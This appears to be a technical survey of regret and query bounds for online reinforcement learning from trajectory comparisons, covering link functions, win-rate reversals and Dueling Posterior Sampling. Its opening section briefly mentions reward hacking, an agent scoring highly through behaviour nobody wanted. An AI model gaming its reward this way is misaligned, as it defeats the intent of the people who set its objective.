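# Regret and query bounds for online reinforcement learning from trajectory comparisons

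## The learning problem and how success is measured

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to act well over a sequence of steps. In its standard form, the environment returns a numerical reward after each action, and the agent tries to maximize the total. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces this reward with comparisons. The agent makes two attempts at a task, a judge (usually a person) says which is better, and the agent must infer from many such answers how to behave. Designers use comparisons when they cannot write a good reward function, since a bad one can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent scores highly through behaviour that nobody wanted.

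In the online version of the problem, the agent gathers its own data while it learns, so it also decides what the judge sees. Theorists try to prove two kinds of bound for this setting. A regret bound limits how much reward the agent loses while learning to behave well, and a query bound limits how many comparisons it has to request.

Practical methods for learning from comparisons came well before theoretical guarantees. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes early methods of direct policy search. One kept a probability distribution over policies, drew two policies from it and updated it after each answer. Work on active preference learning, such as Sadigh and colleagues (2017), aimed to model the judge's preferences accurately and did not consider the reward lost while learning them. Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained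 a deep neural network on comparisons of short trajectory segments and used it as the reward for Atari games and simulated robots. None of this work carried guarantees. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believed to be the first regret bound in the field.

### One round of learning

The environment is an episodic Markov decision process with S states, A actions and a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. At each step the agent sees the current state and takes an action, and the transition model gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and running it for one episode produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in that episode.

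Learning takes T rounds. In each of them the agent goes through the same four steps:

1. It chooses two policies, π₁ and π₂, using everything it has seen so far.
2. It runs each policy for one episode and obtains the trajectories τ₁ and τ₂.
3. It shows both trajectories to the judge and receives one binary answer.
4. It updates its estimates of the transition model and of what the judge values.

Each round contains two episodes of length H, so T rounds take 2TH environment steps (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, 2026). Some papers change the protocol slightly. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026), the agent controls only one of the two policies, and the other trajectory comes from a fixed reference policy, such as an approved controller or a pretrained model.

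The agent observes the states it passes through but not the rewards. In a small environment, it can therefore estimate the transition model by counting transitions, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

### From hidden reward to answers

Most of the theory assumes that the judge's answers depend on a hidden reward r(τ), which is often a sum of rewards for the individual steps. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) allows the more general form r(τ) = w·φ(τ), where φ(τ) is a known vector of d features of the whole trajectory and w is an unknown vector of weights. For Novoseller and colleagues, the features are visit counts, one for each state-action pair, so d = SA. When φ(τ) is not a sum of per-step features, the best action may depend on everything earlier in the episode, and the agent has to search among history-dependent policies.

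The judge answers at random, with odds that depend on the difference in hidden reward:

P(judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂))

Here σ is the link function. The linear link is σ(x) = ½ + cx, with c small enough to keep the result between 0 and 1. The logistic link is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives the Bradley-Terry model. Under the logistic link, two trajectories with equal reward each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A reward difference of 1 gives the better trajectory a 73% chance, and a difference of 5 gives it a 99.3% chance. The formula depends only on reward differences, so adding a constant to the reward of every trajectory does not change the answer probabilities.

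A difference of 6 raises the winning chance to 99.8%, barely more than a difference of 5 does. The two cases are hard to distinguish from the judge's answers because the logistic curve is nearly flat there. The constant κ, the largest value of 1/σ′(x) over all possible differences x, measures how severe this problem can be. An agent that estimates a winning probability from observed answers and then converts it into a difference in reward multiplies its error by up to κ. For the linear link, κ is 1/c. For the logistic link, it is at least 4 and grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, calculate that rewards between −5 and 5 make κ larger than 22,000.

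### Regret

Write V(π) for the expected hidden reward of a policy π, and π⋆ for the policy with the highest V. The regret after T rounds is

Regret(T) = Σₜ [ V(π⋆) − (V(π₁) + V(π₂))/2 ]

where π₁ and π₂ are the policies of round t. If the best policy earns 10 on average and the agent plays policies worth 6 and 8, the round costs 3. Regret that grows more slowly than T (theorists call this sublinear, and √T is the usual target) means that the average loss per round goes to zero.

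Papers use different conventions, which can cause mistakes when comparing bounds. Novoseller and colleagues add the losses of the two policies instead of averaging them, which doubles the regret, and they use T for the number of time steps, which is 2TH in the notation used here. Pavlovic and colleagues call the average defined above "weak" regret, but Ben Yahmed and colleagues call it "average" regret and use "weak" for a more lenient measure that counts only the loss of the better of the two choices.

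Preference regret measures the same shortfall in probability. Pacchiano and colleagues define the chance that policy π beats π′ as σ(V(π) − V(π′)) and charge each round [P(π⋆ beats π₁) + P(π⋆ beats π₂) − 1]/2. A round in which both policies are optimal costs nothing, because each probability is then one half. When w and φ(τ) have length at most 1, they prove for the logistic link that

Regret(T) / (2(e + 1)) ≤ Preference regret(T) ≤ Regret(T) / 2

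If one policy's reward is x higher than another's, the probability that it is preferred exceeds one half by (eˣ − 1)/(2(eˣ + 1)). For x between 0 and 1, the numerator is at least x and the denominator is at most 2(e + 1), about 7.4, which gives the lower bound. Expanding eˣ as a series gives the upper bound. With vectors of length 1, the difference in reward can be as large as 2, a case the written proof does not cover. The inequality still holds there, since the edge at x = 2 is 0.38 and the lower bound requires only 0.27. The lower bound fails once the difference exceeds about 3.5. The edge cannot exceed one half, but the difference in reward has no such limit, so for wide reward ranges the ratio between the two regrets grows in proportion to the range.

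*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) uses another version of preference regret. It averages the judge's probabilities over the trajectories that two policies might produce, whereas Pacchiano and colleagues average the rewards first and then apply σ. The order matters only when the link is curved. Chen and colleagues also sum over the two policies instead of averaging. Their definition has the advantage of requiring no hidden reward, only some policy that every other policy beats at most half the time.

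Bounds on both kinds of regret usually hold with probability at least 1 − δ in every environment that satisfies the assumptions. Bayesian regret is weaker because it averages the loss over a prior distribution on environments and rewards, so it can be low despite heavy losses in environments that are unlikely under the prior.

### Counting episodes and counting questions

In some settings, only the final policy matters, not performance during training. The goal is then to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, an ε-optimal policy, which is one whose expected hidden reward is within ε of the best. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) measure efficiency in two ways. Sample complexity is the number of episodes or steps the agent needs in the environment, and query complexity is the number of comparisons it requests.

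Researchers count comparisons separately from runs of the environment because people supply the comparisons, and their time often costs more than another run. The difference can be enormous in a simulator, where deep learning methods typically run many simulations between one question and the next. Novoseller and colleagues consider settings where each trial is as expensive as the answer that follows it, such as adaptive experiments or robots working with people whose reactions nobody can simulate well. In a clinical trial, for example, asking fewer questions would not justify giving more patients poor treatments.

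A regret bound converts into a sample complexity bound. If regret is at most C√T, a policy drawn at random from those the agent has played falls short of the best by at most C/√T on average, so C²/ε² rounds bring the average shortfall down to ε. A sample complexity bound does not convert back into a regret bound, since an agent judged only on its final policy may perform badly while it explores. Converting a regret bound also does not reduce the number of comparisons, which is T under the four-step protocol above, whatever the agent already knows.

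### Tools for acting under uncertainty

Almost every algorithm in this field starts from a confidence set, which contains the rewards or transition models still consistent with the data at a chosen error probability. In the linear case, let x = φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂) for each past comparison and M = λI + Σ xxᵀ, where λ is a small positive constant. The confidence set is then the ellipsoid of all w satisfying (w − ŵ)ᵀM(w − ŵ) ≤ β², centered at the estimate ŵ. It is narrow in directions that past comparisons have tested and wide in the others. The radius β grows slowly with the number of rounds, and under the logistic link it usually includes a factor κ.

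Optimism means choosing policies by the best value that the confidence set allows. For two policies whose expected features differ by z, the optimistic estimate of the first one's advantage is ŵ·z + β√(zᵀM⁻¹z), the plain estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty. Optimism is useful because a policy with a high estimate either is good or, when tried, produces data that shrink the confidence set.

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, explores through random sampling instead of a bonus. The agent draws one model from its current posterior distribution and plays the policy that is best for that model. In the linear case, it draws w from a normal distribution with mean ŵ and covariance β²M⁻¹ and plays the policy π that maximises w·φ(π). The agent explores while the posterior is wide because the draws vary, and it settles on one policy as the posterior narrows.

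Turning either method into a regret bound requires showing that the confidence set cannot stay wide for long at the points the agent visits. Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension for this purpose in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013). In Chen and colleagues' version, a new point is α-independent of earlier ones if two functions in the class differ by at least α at the new point even though their squared differences at the earlier points sum to at most α². The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every point is independent of its predecessors, at some common scale no smaller than α. It thus counts how many times a learner that has fitted all the earlier points can still be wrong at a new one. With d linear features and no noise, d comparisons in independent directions determine w, so later predictions cannot be wrong. With a tolerance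 α, the count is of order d log(LW/α), where L and W bound the lengths of the feature and weight vectors.

The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) use this count to bound regret. The width of the confidence set can exceed ε at most about as many times as the eluder dimension permits, and regret is at most the sum of the widths, so regret is small when few rounds have large widths. The argument in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) covers rewards and transitions together and applies to both optimism and posterior sampling. However, the lecture notes also show that the eluder dimension is exponentially large even for a single ReLU neuron. For a link function with both steep and flat parts, the bound that Chen and colleagues quote grows with the square of the ratio between the steepest slope and the flattest.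 This ratio is κ/4 for the logistic link.

### Paying for two trajectories, learning from their difference

Novoseller and colleagues identified the obstacle that separates this problem from ordinary reinforcement learning: the agent incurs regret on both trajectories, but the judge's answer depends only on the difference between them.

Suppose that the environment is deterministic, the best route through it is worth 10, and the agent takes a route worth 3 in both of its episodes. It loses 7. The judge sees two identical trajectories and picks one at random, so the agent learns nothing about the reward and can repeat the mistake forever. This cannot happen with ordinary rewards, because the agent would learn that the route is worth 3. Standard proofs for linear bandits (problems with a single state and a single step) rely on adding the feature vector that causes the regret to the matrix M,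 so that every large mistake shrinks the confidence set. Here M contains only differences between the feature vectors of two trajectories, so identical trajectories add nothing to it. Novoseller and colleagues found that the standard proofs do not carry over to this setting.

The learner therefore needs two policies that are both good, to keep regret low, and different enough for the comparison to be informative. GINOP, the bandit algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, handles this by choosing both options in one step. It maximises their combined estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between them. The bonus is zero when the two options are identical.

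Each answer also gives the agent little information. With H = 100, an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning observes 200 rewards over two episodes, but here it gets one bit. Pavlovic and colleagues note that this bit omits the size of the difference and which steps were responsible for it. They regard the problem as strictly harder than learning from aggregate feedback, where the agent receives each episode's total reward as a number. Randomness in the environment adds to the difficulty. The agent chooses policies, but the judge sees only the resulting trajectories, so a good policy can lose a comparison through bad luck.

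Standard methods such as value iteration and Q-learning fail because they estimate the value of a state from observed rewards, and here the learner observes none. Naive optimism also fails, because adding a constant to every reward in a model raises the predicted value without changing how well the model fits the comparisons. The algorithm in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has to prevent this kind of overestimate when it uses comparisons instead of numerical feedback.

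Learning from comparisons may be less inefficient than these difficulties suggest. For bandits, Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove a regret bound in which κ multiplies only a lower-order term, and they conclude that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as learning from observed rewards. But bandits, unlike reinforcement learning problems, have no transitions to learn and no sequence of steps to divide credit among.

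## When comparisons reveal the best policy

In a random environment, a good policy can lose a comparison through bad luck, and the policy with the highest expected reward may lose most of its comparisons. To find that policy, the agent needs to learn how large the differences in reward are, and some judges give no information about this even after unlimited comparisons.

### Win rate against expected reward

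Xu and colleagues give an example with a judge who never makes a mistake. A lottery policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, while a constant policy always earns 0.01. The lottery's expected reward is 0.1, ten times the constant policy's, but it wins only the 10% of comparisons in which it pays out. Even if the lottery paid out 49% of the time, the constant policy would win most comparisons while earning about a fiftieth as much on average.

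Their Proposition 1 shows that win rates can also form a cycle. In the environment they use for the proof, the agent chooses one of three actions and then lands in a state with a fixed reward. This gives three policies, here called X, Y and Z:

| Policy | Reward | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 |
| Y | always 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Z | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.30 |

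Y beats X in 80% of comparisons because X usually earns 0.01. Z beats Y in 60%. X beats Z in 52%, because X wins whenever Z earns 0 (40% of the time) and when Z earns 0.5 but X earns 1 (another 12%). Each policy loses to one of the others, and Z, which earns the most on average, loses to X. When there is a cycle like this, some researchers look for a von Neumann winner, a randomized policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, but such a policy may not maximize expected reward.

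A judge who answers at random according to the logistic link can produce the same reversals. Suppose that the lottery pays 10 with probability 0.1, for an expected reward of 1, and the constant policy always earns 0.9. The lottery wins a comparison with probability

0.1·σ(9.1) + 0.9·σ(−0.9) ≈ 0.1·0.9999 + 0.9·0.289 ≈ 0.36

The better policy loses 64% of the time. The logistic curve flattens, so a win by 9.1 counts for little more than a win by 5, while the frequent small losses count almost in full. Cycles can also persist. If every reward in the table is 500 times larger, the smallest difference between two outcomes is 5, and the logistic judge picks the better outcome in at least 99.3% of comparisons. Y then beats X in 79.5% of comparisons, Z beats Y in 60%, and X beats Z in 51.8%.

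Reversals cannot happen with a linear link, because the average of ½ + c(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)) over random trajectories is ½ plus c times the difference in expected reward. The policy with the higher expected reward therefore wins more than half the time. With c = 0.05, the lottery with expected reward 1 beats the constant reward of 0.9 in 50.5% of comparisons.

### Recovering the reward from the answers

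An agent that knows the logistic link can still find the better policy if it looks at individual trajectories. Trajectories in which the lottery pays 10 beat the constant policy with probability σ(9.1), and the others beat it with probability σ(−0.9). The agent can estimate both probabilities and invert σ to recover the differences in reward, 9.1 and −0.9. Their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.1·9.1 − 0.9·0.9 = 0.1, which is the lottery's advantage. The agent must invert the link before averaging. Recovering the differences can take many comparisons, because a trajectory with an advantage of 9.1 loses only about once in 9,000 comparisons, and κ measures the resulting loss of precision.

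Pacchiano and colleagues avoid reversals by defining the probability that one policy beats another by applying σ to expected rewards. Under this definition, the lottery beats the constant policy with probability σ(0.1), about 52.5%, although a judge comparing their trajectories would choose the lottery 36% of the time. Their proof that regret and preference regret are equivalent uses this definition. It does not extend to versions of preference regret that average the judge's probabilities over trajectories, such as the one Chen and colleagues use. If these two policies were the only options, an agent that minimized such an average version would settle on the constant policy.

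Xu and colleagues instead make an assumption about win rates. Their Assumption 1 requires a constant C₀ > 0 such that, whenever policy π has a higher expected reward than π′ from some state,

P(π beats π′ from that state) − ½ ≥ C₀ · (difference in expected reward)

The probability is over random trajectories from the two policies. The assumption, which their algorithms depend on, guarantees that the reward-maximizing policy beats every worse policy more than half the time. An agent can therefore find that policy from win rates alone, without knowing the link function or estimating a reward.

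They prove that the assumption holds when the link is linear, and when transitions are deterministic and the judge picks the better trajectory with a fixed probability above one half. Deterministic transitions help because each deterministic policy then produces only one trajectory. They also remark that the assumption holds under the Bradley-Terry model, but this is true only if the model applies to the expected rewards of policies, as in Pacchiano and colleagues' definition. If it applies to trajectories, the assumption can fail even when all rewards lie between 0 and 1. For example, a policy that earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, and 0 otherwise, has a higher expected reward than one that always earns 0.095, but it wins only 49.98% of comparisons. With rewards in this range, the logistic curve is close to a straight line and reversals can occur only when expected rewards differ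 by less than 0.02, but wider ranges allow larger errors.

### Why an unknown constant does no harm

The answers depend only on differences in reward, so they do not reveal a constant added to every trajectory's reward. This does not affect the choice of policy, because the constant raises every policy's expected reward equally. The agent can fix the constant by giving some reference trajectory a reward of zero.

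Episode length matters when the judge compares single steps or short segments. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, also consider comparisons between two state-action pairs, which determine the reward of each step only up to a constant c. If every episode has H steps, the constant adds cH to the total reward of every trajectory, so the best policy stays the same. If episodes can end early, the constant can change which policy is best. Suppose that a two-step route is worth 3 and a five-step route is worth 2. Adding 1 to the reward of each step makes them worth 5 and 7, so the agent now prefers the longer route. Comparisons of complete trajectories would reveal this error, but comparisons of equally long segments would not.

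The agent can also find the best policy without knowing the scale. If the judge's answers follow σ(γx) with a logistic σ and an unknown positive γ, the agent recovers every difference x multiplied by γ, which preserves the order of the policies. The agent still needs to know the relative sizes of the differences.

### Why the link must be known and must not be flat

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent who does not know the link may be unable to identify the best policy, even if only two links are possible (their Lemma 2). Consider three final states: top, middle and bottom. The agent knows the transition model and every answer probability exactly:

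- Top beats middle with probability 0.7.
- Middle beats bottom with probability 0.8.
- Top beats bottom with probability 0.903.

If the link is logistic, the rewards are 0.847, 0 and −1.386. The other possible link is piecewise linear, with slope 1 for differences from 0 to 0.3, slope 0.516 for larger differences, and symmetric behavior for negative differences. Under this link, rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3 give the same three probabilities.

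The agent now chooses between a safe action, which always leads to the middle state, and a gamble, which leads to the top with probability 0.61 and to the bottom with probability 0.39. The safe action is worth 0 under both links. The gamble is worth about −0.024 if the link is logistic and +0.005 if it is piecewise linear, so the best action depends on which link is correct, and no further comparison of trajectories can settle that. (The published proof has the probabilities 0.61 and 0.39 the wrong way round, which makes the safe action best under both links. Swapping them repairs the argument.)

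The two links can disagree about whether to gamble because they imply different relative sizes for the gaps between the states. The gamble breaks even at a 62.1% chance of reaching the top under the logistic link and at 60% under the other, so the links disagree only when the chance is between these values. A wrong choice in this example reduces expected reward very little. If transitions were deterministic, the agent would not need to know the link, because comparisons reveal the best trajectory under any increasing link.

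Knowing the link function is not enough to find the best policy if the function is flat. In Wang and colleagues' Lemma 3, the judge always chooses the better trajectory, so the link is a step function. The top state always beats the middle one, and both always beat the bottom one. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these answers, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. A gamble that leads to the top or the bottom with equal probability is worth −0.25 under the first set of rewards and +0.25 under the second, while the safe action is worth 0 under both. The better action therefore depends on the distances between the rewards, and the answers reveal only their order.

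For this reason, Wang and colleagues assume that the link is known and that its slope is at least some α > 0 over the whole range of possible differences, so κ is at most 1/α. This condition is sufficient but not always necessary. The logistic curve's slope has no positive lower bound when rewards are unbounded, but each probability still corresponds to exactly one difference, so an agent with infinite data could recover the reward. However, no fixed number of comparisons is enough for every such problem.

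### How much the judge's errors can reveal

A judge who sometimes errs can therefore be more useful than a perfect one, because the error rate shows how close two trajectories are. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, study how much an agent can lose without this information. They treat a language model as a system that assigns each query to one of m strategies learned in pretraining but cannot tell all queries apart. Each strategy works well on some queries and badly on others, so it resembles a policy with random outcomes. For every such model and every learning algorithm, they construct a reward function for which the trained model is worse than the best achievable one by a factor of order √m, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. This is much stronger than Wang and colleagues' result, which shows only that the best policy cannot be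 identified.

Zhao and colleagues also show that random errors are not always enough. Suppose the judge prefers a response worth u to one worth v with probability u/(u + v). This is also a Bradley-Terry model, but the odds depend on the ratio of the rewards instead of their difference. The loss can then reach a factor of order m. Multiplying all the rewards for one query by 100 does not change these probabilities, so the agent cannot learn which queries matter most. Under the usual logistic link, the comparisons leave only an added constant unknown for each query, which does not affect the best choice. Zhao and colleagues note that a small number of numerical scores, of order log²m, can keep the loss within a constant factor.

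They suspect that win rates mislead in practice when people judge reasoning. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they selected two correct answers, one of which included backtracking (returning to an earlier step to check or correct it). Gemini 2.0 Pro, used in place of a human judge, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. But the experiment left out problems where backtracking turns a wrong answer into a right one, so it shows a preference against the style but does not measure the strategy's overall win rate.

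Another approach changes what the judge compares. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, assume an increasing, symmetric link of unknown shape and ask the judge to compare two batches of D trajectories by their average reward. Their algorithm makes a small random change to the policy, takes a majority vote over several such comparisons, and moves the policy toward the winner. It needs only the sign of the difference in expected reward. Averaging reduces the effect of chance, so the judge can reliably order policies whose expected rewards differ by more than about H/√D, ignoring logarithmic factors. Wang and colleagues' Lemma 2 does not rule this out because it concerns comparisons of single trajectories.

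The batches may have to be very large. The lottery that pays 10 with probability 0.1 has a standard deviation of 3, so the average of 900 trajectories still has a standard deviation of 0.1, as large as the lottery's advantage over the constant 0.9. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to judge the average of a large batch accurately. Their theorem also guarantees only convergence toward a stationary policy, one that small changes do not noticeably improve but that may be far from the best.

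In their experiments, assuming the wrong link reduced performance. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, an earlier algorithm of theirs that assumes a logistic link scored 1,734 when the judge used a logistic link and 1,346 when the judge used a linear one. Sign-SZPO scored 1,589 with the logistic judge and 1,542 with the linear judge. These tests compared single trajectories in a mostly deterministic environment, so they provide little evidence about reversals caused by luck.

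All of these results assume that one link applies to every pair of trajectories. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers judges who find some differences harder to notice than others. An answer probability near one half may mean that two options are almost equally good, or that the judge missed an important difference. Comparisons alone generally cannot distinguish these explanations, and a fitted Bradley-Terry model can rank the options incorrectly. The paper also reports cycles that sampling noise does not explain in human votes between language models on Chatbot Arena, and attributes them to limited attention. However, cycles between models do not by themselves show that judges have limited attention, because a model's answers vary in quality. As policies X, Y and Z show, a judge with one fixed reward for individual outcomes can also produce cycles.

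## Posterior sampling: Dueling Posterior Sampling and its successors

An agent that knows the link function can recover differences in hidden reward from comparisons, but it still has to decide which trajectories to compare. Novoseller and colleagues' Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS) chooses them by drawing two possible environments at random from its posterior in each round and playing the best policy for each. It then asks the judge which trajectory is better. DPS combines two earlier algorithms. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) draws one environment per episode and learns from observed rewards. Self-Sparring, a bandit algorithm, draws several samples from its posterior and compares the best action under each.

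DPS needs finitely many states and actions. Its regret bound also assumes that a trajectory's hidden reward is the sum of its per-step rewards and that the link is linear, σ(z) = ½ + cz. The slope c can be unknown, because the agent can learn the rewards already multiplied by c. The judge then prefers τ₁ with probability ½ + r·x, where r is the vector of the SA scaled rewards and x is τ₁'s vector of state-action visit counts minus τ₂'s.

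### One round, with numbers

A round of DPS has five steps:

1. Draw a transition model. For each state-action pair, the agent keeps a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over probability vectors) for the next state. It starts with a small positive count for each possible next state and adds 1 each time it observes that transition.
2. Draw a reward vector from a normal distribution with mean r̂ and covariance β²M⁻¹.
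3. Find the best policy for this draw by value iteration. Working backwards from the last step, the agent picks the action in each state with the highest sampled reward plus expected value of the next state.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with independent draws to get the second policy. Run both policies and record y = ½ if the judge prefers τ₁ and y = −½ otherwise.
5. Update the transition counts, then set M = λI + Σ xxᵀ and r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ yx, with λ at least 1. This is Bayesian linear regression of the answers on the differences in visit counts.

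Consider an environment with states 1 and 2, actions a and b, and H = 3. Every episode starts in state 1. In τ₁ the agent takes b, moves to state 2, and takes a twice. In τ₂ it takes a three times and never leaves state 1. The judge prefers τ₁. With λ = 1, the update is r̂ = yx/(1 + x·x) = x/30:

| State and action | Visits in τ₁ | Visits in τ₂ | x | Estimated reward | Variance (times β²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
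| 1, a | 0 | 3 | −3 | −0.100 | 0.40 |
| 1, b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.033 | 0.93 |
| 2, a | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.067 | 0.73 |
| 2, b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Before the comparison, every estimate was 0 and every variance was 1. The transition counts change too. If each count started at 1 and action a led back to state 1 all three times, the estimated probability of staying there rises from 1/2 to 4/5.

One comparison cannot show whether τ₁ won because of b in state 1 or a in state 2, so the regression divides the credit in proportion to the visits. Later comparisons can separate the two. Suppose that in the next round both trajectories start with b, then one takes a twice and the other takes b twice, and the judge prefers the one that takes a. The estimate for a in state 2 rises to 0.134, the estimate for b in state 2 falls to −0.092, and the estimate for b in state 1 falls to 0.021.

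The draws are still very noisy after the first comparison. β depends on the noise level, the error probability δ and a known bound on the length of r. If these are 1, 0.1 and 0.3, β is about 3. The sampled reward for a in state 1 then has a standard deviation of 1.9, although the estimated reward is only −0.1.

The entries of x always sum to zero because both trajectories have H steps, so no comparison can reduce the variance in the direction (1, 1, 1, 1). Moving in this direction adds the same constant to every reward, which does not change the best policy.

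### Why the linear-bandit proof fails

Standard proofs for linear bandits add up the uncertainty φᵀM⁻¹φ about the option played in each round, where φ is the option's feature vector and M starts at λI and gains φφᵀ after each play. For example, if λ = 1 and the same option, with φ = (3, 0, 0, 0), is played every round, the uncertainty after n plays is 9/(1 + 9n), or about 1/n, so the sum over T rounds is about log T.

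Novoseller and colleagues found in their Appendix C that this step does not carry over to comparisons, where identical trajectories leave M unchanged. If both trajectories have visit counts (3, 0, 0, 0) in every round, the uncertainty stays at 9 and the sum is 9T, which gives no sublinear bound. A proof for comparisons has to relate the loss to what the agent learns from the difference between the trajectories, and the information ratio does this directly.

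### The proof in three stages

The proof first shows consistency, meaning that both policies converge to the best one. Suppose the agent stops taking some action in a state that it keeps visiting. New comparisons then no longer narrow the posterior for that action's reward, so every later round has at least a fixed positive chance of drawing a reward high enough to make the agent take the action. The agent must eventually take it again, which contradicts the assumption. It therefore visits every reachable state-action pair infinitely often, and the Dirichlet distributions converge to the true transition probabilities.

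The argument for the rewards depends on two independent draws. Suppose the posterior stays wide in some direction v. Then, with at least a fixed positive probability, one draw points almost along v and the other almost along −v. The two policies optimize nearly opposite rewards, so their visit counts differ along v and the comparison adds to M in that direction. The posterior must therefore narrow in every direction that affects the choice of policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that each policy is optimal approaches 1.

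The second stage bounds the regret of one policy, π₁, while the opponent π₂ comes from a fixed distribution. Under the linear link, the expected answer is V(π₁) − V(π₂) in scaled rewards. If the agent played π⋆ in place of π₁, the expected answer would be V(π⋆) − V(π₂). The opponent cancels when these are subtracted, leaving V(π⋆) − V(π₁), which is exactly the loss from playing π₁. The information ratio compares this loss with what the agent learns:

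Γ = (expected loss of π₁)² / (information gained about which policy is best)

The denominator is the mutual information between π⋆ and the data from the round, given all earlier data. When Γ is small, the agent can lose a lot only in rounds that reveal a lot about π⋆. If Γ never exceeds some Γ̄, the loss in each round is at most √(Γ̄ × information gained). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the total loss over T rounds is at most √(Γ̄ T × total information). The total information cannot exceed the initial entropy of π⋆, which is at most SH log A because there are A^(SH) deterministic policies.

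Novoseller and colleagues show that Γ is at most SA/2 when the agent knows the transitions, and that its limit is at most SA/2 when the agent has to learn them. Their proof, adapted from Russo and Van Roy's argument for bandits, uses a matrix with a row for each policy the agent might play and a column for each policy that might be best. Each entry is the change in the row policy's expected answer if the agent learned that the column policy was best, weighted by the square root of the product of the two policies' probabilities. Posterior sampling plays each policy with the probability that it is best, so the diagonal entries add up to the expected loss. The squared entries add up to at most half the information gained, since the two possible answers, ½ and −½, are 1 apart. The matrix has rank at most SA, because r has SA components. The square of the diagonal sum is at most the rank times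 the sum of squared entries, which gives the bound of SA/2 on Γ. The regret of π₁ is then at most S√(AHT log A / 2).

In DPS itself, the opponent also changes as the agent learns. The third stage uses consistency to show that its distribution converges. The mutual information then converges too, and the limit of Γ is still at most SA/2. The same reasoning applies to π₂ with the roles exchanged. The final result, Theorem 3, states that with probability 1 − δ the Bayesian regret has an asymptotic rate of S√(2AT log A), where T counts time steps. With T rounds and regret averaged over the two policies, this becomes S√(AHT log A). (Averaging the two one-sided bounds gives a result smaller by a factor of √2, because the one-sided theorem counts the steps of only one policy.)

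These rates use rewards multiplied by c, so the regret in the original units is larger by a factor of κ = 1/c. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by as much as H, and the linear link stays between 0 and 1 only if c is at most 1/(2H). With c = 1/(2H), the rate is of order HS√(AT log A), where T counts time steps. This matches the PSRL bound of order HS√(AT log(SAT)) up to logarithmic factors, even though PSRL observes every reward. However, the PSRL bound holds for finite T, while the DPS rate holds only in the limit.

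### Experiments

Novoseller and colleagues tested DPS in three types of simulated environment, with 100 runs of each algorithm. RiverSwim has six states and two actions. Always taking one action quickly earns a small reward, but the best policy always takes the other and reaches a much larger one. The random environments have 10 states and 5 actions. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to build momentum to climb a hill, and the agent sees its position and speed on a 10 × 10 grid. Simulated judges compared total rewards using a linear link or a logistic link with one of four noise levels.

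DPS clearly outperformed Every-Visit Preference Monte Carlo (EPMC), an earlier comparison-based method that explores by taking random actions. It was also competitive with PSRL, which received the true reward at every step. DPS often performed best when it estimated rewards with Gaussian processes, which are more flexible than linear regression, but the regret proof does not cover Gaussian processes. Mountain Car also falls outside the theory because its episodes vary in length.

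In RiverSwim, most versions of DPS did best at the second-lowest noise level, not the lowest, where the judge is almost perfect. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of escaping the small reward when the answers contain little noise. This is probably because an almost perfect judge gives the same answer for a small improvement as for a large one, so linear regression overestimates the small reward. A noisier judge picks the slightly better trajectory only a little more than half the time.

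### What the DPS bound leaves open

The linear link is the most restrictive assumption, because the opponent cancels from the expected loss only when the link is linear. DPS can also converge to the wrong policy if the judge's link is logistic. In the earlier example, a lottery pays 10 with probability 0.1 and a constant policy always earns 0.9. Linear regression on comparisons between the two would estimate that a winning lottery trajectory is about 0.50 better than the constant one and a losing trajectory is about 0.21 worse. The lottery's average advantage would be 0.1·0.50 − 0.9·0.21 ≈ −0.14, so DPS would converge to the constant policy even though the lottery has the higher expected reward.

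The assumption that rewards are additive also matters, because visit counts cannot represent the hidden reward if the judge cares about the order of events or about whether something happened at least once.

The bound also gives no guarantee for any particular number of rounds. Novoseller and colleagues argue that treating the transitions asymptotically is reasonable because the agent observes them directly and should learn them much faster than the rewards. But the consistency argument requires the agent to visit every reachable state-action pair many times, which can take exponentially long in H. If reaching a state requires H transitions that each have probability ½, the agent needs about 2^H episodes to see it once. Such a state hardly affects regret, so the delay may come from the proof method rather than the algorithm. The proof doesn't settle this because it doesn't bound the regret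 before convergence.

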